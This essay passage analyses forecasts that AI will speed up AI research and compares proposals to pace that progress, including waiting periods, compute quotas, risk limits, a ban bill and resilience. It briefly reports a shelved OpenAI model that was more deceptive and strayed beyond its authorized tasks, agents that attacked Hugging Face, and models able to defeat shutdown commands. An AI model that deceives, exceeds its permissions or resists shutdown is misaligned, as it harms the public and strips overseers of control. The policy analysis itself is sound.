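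The example also shows why the contrary evidence matters for a forecast. If people still need two days for the second part, no improvement in the first can speed up the project more than fivefold. Progress would then level off, whereas the policy's definition requires it to keep accelerating. Anthropic's staff described early signs that AI could soon do more on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has the least evidence about them, even though they matter most to the forecast.

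### OpenAI's shelved model

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

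OpenAI made the specific and costly decision to withhold a model from customers because of something it had observed in that model, whereas Anthropic responded to a forecast about its research as a whole with reports and security work. Test results make it easier to justify stopping a particular release, but a company gets them only after it has built the model. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't necessarily stop employees from using it to build the next one, so OpenAI's decision is weak evidence about how a company would handle automated research.

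It does show that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release despite competition. The sacrifice was fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Advanced models are also becoming harder to test and monitor, so a company that relies on observed failures may find fewer even if the danger has not fallen.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must then match their safeguards. If rivals are close behind and nobody knows how safe their models are, Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it says it would strongly consider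 a pause.

Secrecy makes both situations hard to verify. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly so that competitors would not learn how to speed up, and its competitors have the same reason to hide their progress. Each company can sincerely promise to slow down if it gets proof about the others, while withholding the proof that the others need from it.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Whether that is right depends on how the others respond. For illustration, suppose three developers each independently have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The total risk is about 5.9%. If one pauses and the others don't change, it falls to about 4.0%. The pause would be useless only if it raised the risk from each of the others to about 3%, for example because they rushed or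 lost the benefit of the careful company's safety research. The argument against pausing alone depends on an effect of that kind, but the policy doesn't include an estimate of its size.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives little assurance, so Anthropic may just be more honest in the new policy, but the change leaves less for anyone to enforce. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document, so breaking this policy would not automatically violate state law.

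Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its business therefore depends on a development that its safety policy treats as a warning sign, and its executives decide how serious that warning is.

Self-policing has still produced evidence that no law required. Anthropic gave METR access and showed it the private version of the August report, which METR then criticized in public. But Anthropic chose what to disclose, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the full assessment. Legislators could then examine the redacted evidence, and Anthropic's competitors would not see it as long as the legislators kept it confidential.

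## Proposals to limit the speed of AI that improves AI

Anthropic's promise to delay development depends on what its competitors do, whereas a law could make every developer slow down. During 2026, employees of AI companies, a forecasting group, Anthropic's chief executive and two members of Congress all proposed ways to limit how fast AI improves AI. The proposals differ on what to measure, who should enforce the limit and when it should end. Congress has enacted none of them. Some researchers think governments should concentrate instead on making society harder to damage.

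### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The count later reached 1,324 (Willison). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (Reece, 2026).

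The signers wanted governments to develop the means to slow automated AI research, but not to use them yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They also did not say what to measure, who would enforce a limit or what would trigger it. Earlier campaigns asked for more. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months, and more than 50,000 people have signed a later letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

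OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already said they would support slowing down if others did too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). These statements require nothing of the companies until somebody defines what slowing down means, but they make it harder for them to oppose the idea later.

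### Amodei's proposals, from testing to a speed limit

Amodei published three essays on the subject between June and November, each asking for more than the last. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argued that transparency laws had been right while nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take, because stricter rules might have missed the real risks. He thought Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had ended that uncertainty. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models like airplanes, requiring tests and audits and giving the government power to have a release "blocked or reversed" if a model failed.

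The comparison with airplanes is useful, but it makes AI testing look better than it is. Aviation regulators know fairly well which failures make a plane crash, but model evaluators still disagree about what a good or bad test result means. A check at release also misses the developer's earlier internal use of the model.

By September, Amodei thought the pace of AI development had become a problem. He argued this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast was his personal judgment about how capable and how badly behaved future agents would be, so it deserves less weight than a measured trend.

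Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about controlling capable models from the weak ones they had then. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

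In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on these ideas. Developers would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and the government or licensed organizations would test it. Officials could follow a defined procedure to block training, internal use or release. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

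The most specific new measure was a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could not use it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period substantially. The developer could still sell the model or use it for other work, and evaluators would have time to study it before it was used to develop its successor.

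### How much time a waiting period buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a rule requiring a 60–90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

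A simple example shows where the delay comes from. Suppose a developer needs six months to build its next model with the AI it has now, and each new model then multiplies the speed of research by *f*. During a waiting period of *w* months, researchers keep working with the older model. As long as the wait ends before they finish the next model, it delays that model by

extra time = *w* × (1 − 1/*f*)

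The table gives the time needed to build five models one after another. The figures are invented, and 75 days counts as 2.5 months. The last column uses the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project has suggested.

| Effect of each new model on research speed | No wait | 75-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| 10% faster | 25.0 months | 25.9 months | 27.8 months |
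| 50% faster | 15.6 months | 18.7 months | 23.7 months |

The wait causes no delay if new models don't speed up research, but it delays progress by months if they speed it up a lot. The delay therefore grows with the danger, which is rare among the measures in this debate. Research still accelerates, though. With the 75-day wait and models that each make research 50% faster, the fifth model takes less than a third as long to build as the first.

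The effect of such a limit depends heavily on how "significantly greater capabilities" is defined. A developer could release many small updates and claim that none qualified. It could also use a new model to write training data and claim that this was ordinary work, not AI research. Legislators could close the first loophole by requiring each model to be compared with the one the developer was using a set number of months earlier, so that small improvements would add up.

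### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project published its own options in August, a week after the open letter, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues had spent most of a week on the options and called them tentative. They thought the government could impose a limit almost immediately, but that preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

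| Option | What officials measure | Who checks | How it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on improving frontier models | Whether all computing power goes to serving customers | Several methods would work | Replaced once rules for resuming training are ready |
| Computing quotas | Shares spent on customers (say 70%) and published safety research (say 25%) | Outside auditors inside the companies | Officials adjust the shares as capabilities change |
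| Limit on models used for AI research | Time since the model finished training, perhaps nine months | An enforcer would need records of internal use | The permitted level of capability could rise over time |
| Maximum risk | The estimated chance of an existential catastrophe | Several independent risk assessors | Development speeds up when the safety case is strong |

An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest option and moving toward the limit on risk, with either the quotas or the limit on research models as an intermediate step.

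The quotas would leave at most 5% of a company's computing power for unpublished work on better models. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so if it used that share to improve its models, it would give the improvements to its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research.

A quota set as a fixed share of computing power limits research less as companies buy more chips. Suppose a developer now spends half its computing power on research, and the quota cuts this to 5%. If its total computing power grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning projected for the industry, research will have as much computing power as it did before the quota in about 20 months. Officials would have to keep tightening the quota to hold research computing constant, which is one reason the plan includes regular tests of capability.

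The limit on risk comes closest to what a government wants, since it would let safe work go ahead quickly. But nobody can measure such a risk well. Forecasters disagreed widely even about major biological outbreaks, which have happened before. The suggested limit is also looser than it sounds, because a company that ran a 1% risk every month would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse subjective assessments more easily than a count of chips.

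### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, before releasing its full text (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as defeating a shutdown command. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

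The bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary does not specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert, or how broad the range must be. A company facing dissolution would need a much clearer boundary, because a prosecutor could argue that some current models already qualify by outperforming most people on many written tests.

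A serious argument for a ban is that every other proposal assumes developers or officials can recognize dangerous progress in time and will then act, although they have commercial and political reasons to keep going. A ban puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build the system. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, developing one slowly and with good audits still produces a system that nobody knows how to control.

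But the pause has no fixed end. It would last until the agency finished its rules, and such work can fall far behind schedule, as the EU's harmonised standards have. If progress turned out to be slow, the country would lose years of improvements in medicine and other fields and gain very little safety. A future Congress could repeal the law, but companies would have lost staff and investment by then, and an agency created to prevent superintelligence would have little reason to recommend its own closure.

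### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take fast progress seriously but expect its effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on capability. A model might propose a new drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials would still take years. To get the benefit, they argue, we need to find out whether testing can be made faster and more efficient, and slowing the model would not help with that.

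Narayanan made a related point in a 2025 exchange, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* As Cotra summarized it there, developers of self-driving cars and similar products have to try them in the real world to find their failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects. On this view, these constraints already limit how fast many uses of AI can develop.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt some of the evidence for runaway progress. Most tests of automated AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. AI agents have so far failed their trials on real research questions, which they plan to repeat. If the chasm persists, a government that imposed a pause would give up a great deal to prevent an acceleration that would not have happened anyway.

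Kapoor and colleagues' strongest argument holds even if AI progresses quickly. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society needs defenses that work even when a developer is careless or an attacker runs an open model at home. A hospital that can restore its records after an attack is safer whichever model the attacker used, even if they used none. A limit on American developers protects the hospital from only some attackers, and only for a while. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but object to making it the main defense.

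Efforts to build resilience are lagging. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Slow institutions delay new medicines and job losses, but they protect people much less from criminals, who can use a model without a clinical trial or a purchasing committee's approval. AI developers can also use a new model on their own code without waiting for the public to adopt it. The bottleneck argument is therefore weakest for automated research inside AI companies, where the proposed speed limits would apply.

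This makes the two approaches less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest. If operators need three years to secure a water system and attackers will have a dangerous new tool in two, a one-year delay is very valuable because it gives the operators time to finish, but it has almost no value if nobody starts the work.

### China, concentrated power and cheating

Competition with China is the most common objection to slowing down. If the United States delays its own developers and China does not follow, the danger may arrive at about the same time from a country over which American regulators have no authority. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers partly depend on American progress. They train their models on the answers of American models, a method called *distillation*, and could also steal algorithms. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Mowshowitz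 (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he supports three bills to restrain China in other ways.

Whether these replies succeed depends on how long the delay lasts. If China is eight months behind, a waiting period that delays the United States by four months uses up half the lead, or less if China also slows down. A slowdown of many years would use up any plausible lead. Lifland thinks a slowdown of that length is necessary to make the risk very small, so he wants an immediate pause followed by a determined attempt to reach a deal with China. If talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. His plan is consistent, but it relies on an agreement that neither government has come close to making. Amodei's plan would require less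 diplomacy but, if Lifland is right about the science, would provide much less safety.

A second worry is that these proposals could concentrate power. Officials who can block a model can also punish a company they dislike, and the Commerce Department's unexplained order against Anthropic in June quickly raised that suspicion. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to address this. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while risk assessment is so immature, though he still prefers government control to letting companies judge their own work. Power can also concentrate inside companies if a rule delays releases but lets developers keep using their best models privately. The waiting period and the quotas reduce this problem because both restrict research inside the company while leaving it free to serve customers.

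Compliance is also difficult to verify. Outsiders cannot see training runs or how models are used, so a company that cheated could gain months on the others. The main proposed remedy is to embed evaluators in the companies, which Amodei compares to the way some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators could examine logs showing which model did which work. But a company may redact their findings, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, so a law would have to guarantee that evaluators can report to the government in full.

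A speed limit would also need enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on similar grounds, saying its steps had "unstated prerequisites". A legislature can require audits faster than anyone can train auditors or agree on tests. Checking a foreign rival is harder still, because China and the United States would each have to admit inspectors and trust the other not to use them as spies.

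### Who stands to gain

A shared slowdown would suit the leading developers in some ways. They could spend more on safety without losing ground to one another or, as Amodei puts it, "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Large companies can also afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would make it harder for cheaper rivals to catch up.

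Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its own waiting period (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect the policy to ruin the business. But Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with regulations. Neither position is convenient for Anthropic, so self-interest alone does not explain his proposals.

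The other approaches have beneficiaries too. The quotas would give customers more computing power, and a limit on risk would create steady business for assessors. A pause could protect companies that already sell good models from new competitors, if the law let them keep selling. Resilience appeals to developers because it doesn't restrict their products. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI" (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). Kapoor and colleagues set out their position while launching a nonprofit to study resilience. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but legislators should ask for evidence from people with no stake in the outcome.

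### Comparing the proposals in slow and fast futures

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the arguments above, since nobody has tried most of these measures.

| Proposal | Cost if progress is slow | Protection if it accelerates | Reversibility | Effect on misuse | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and embedded evaluators | Low | Early warning, no delay | Easy | Finds weak safeguards sooner | None, unless they test for bias |
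| Compulsory testing with power to block | Moderate | High if tests work | Officials can lift a block, but the agency will probably stay | Can stop unsafe releases | Little |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Very low | A few months | Easy, ends by itself for each model | Small delay | None |
| Computing quotas | High | Large at first, then weaker | Moderate | Mixed, since criminals are customers too | May speed the spread of biased tools |
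| Pause and ban | Very high | Very high if other countries join | Hard | Delays new abilities, leaves old models | Leaves current hiring software in use |
| Resilience | Moderate, with benefits anyway | Partial, may come too late | Easy | Large, including for open models | Depends on which institutions change |

Embedded evaluators and resilience are worth having whether or not AI progress accelerates. Evaluators would produce evidence about ordinary safety failures even if progress stalled, and secure hospitals and water systems are useful without any advance in AI. Compulsory testing is probably worthwhile in both cases too, because existing models can help with cyberattacks, but only if the law includes deadlines and appeals to limit the harm from blocking a harmless model.

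The waiting period helps only if AI accelerates research, but its downsides are otherwise so small that a government could adopt it without being confident in the forecast. Quotas and a pause also help only if AI accelerates research, but their downsides are large if it does not.

In the worked choice between waiting, preparing and a full rule, preparation cost at most 32, even in the fast case, so a pause that cost 40 would never be the best policy. But if AI moves so quickly that a prepared government still suffers 80 in damage before its rule takes effect, instead of 20, preparation would cost 2 + 90*p*, where *p* is the probability of fast progress. The pause would then be better once *p* exceeded about 42%. The disagreement over a pause is therefore partly about whether officials could react in time. Rehearsals would help answer that, so Congress could write the pause into law now, with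 a published trigger and an expiry date, and have the agency practice carrying it out.

None of the proposals does much for fairness. A rejected job applicant gains nothing from slower frontier research, because employers can keep using the same software. Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas is the most relevant here, because a law that slowed frontier research but also stopped states from strengthening their rules on discrimination could leave that applicant worse off.

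### What governments and companies have agreed to

As of early December 2026, no American law limits the speed of AI research. The June executive order covers voluntary testing shortly before release. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, a company team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

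Six weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that six countries and ten companies had signed. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, which no longer include Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026)). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both the American and the French lists.

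The firmest promise in the Paris text is that developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also commit to disclose their models' abilities and known risks. Other commitments are weaker: developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories "recognize the value" of better incident reporting. The promise to comply with national safety standards adds little in countries without such standards. Stanciuc reported criticism from the French group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak to be effective. The declaration also sets no common limit on risk. Almost any slowdown would require a way to shut models down, but the signatories did not commit to slowing down.

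Anthropic has gone further on its own, adopting a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The training delay would delay progress by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low because Anthropic's other research continues.
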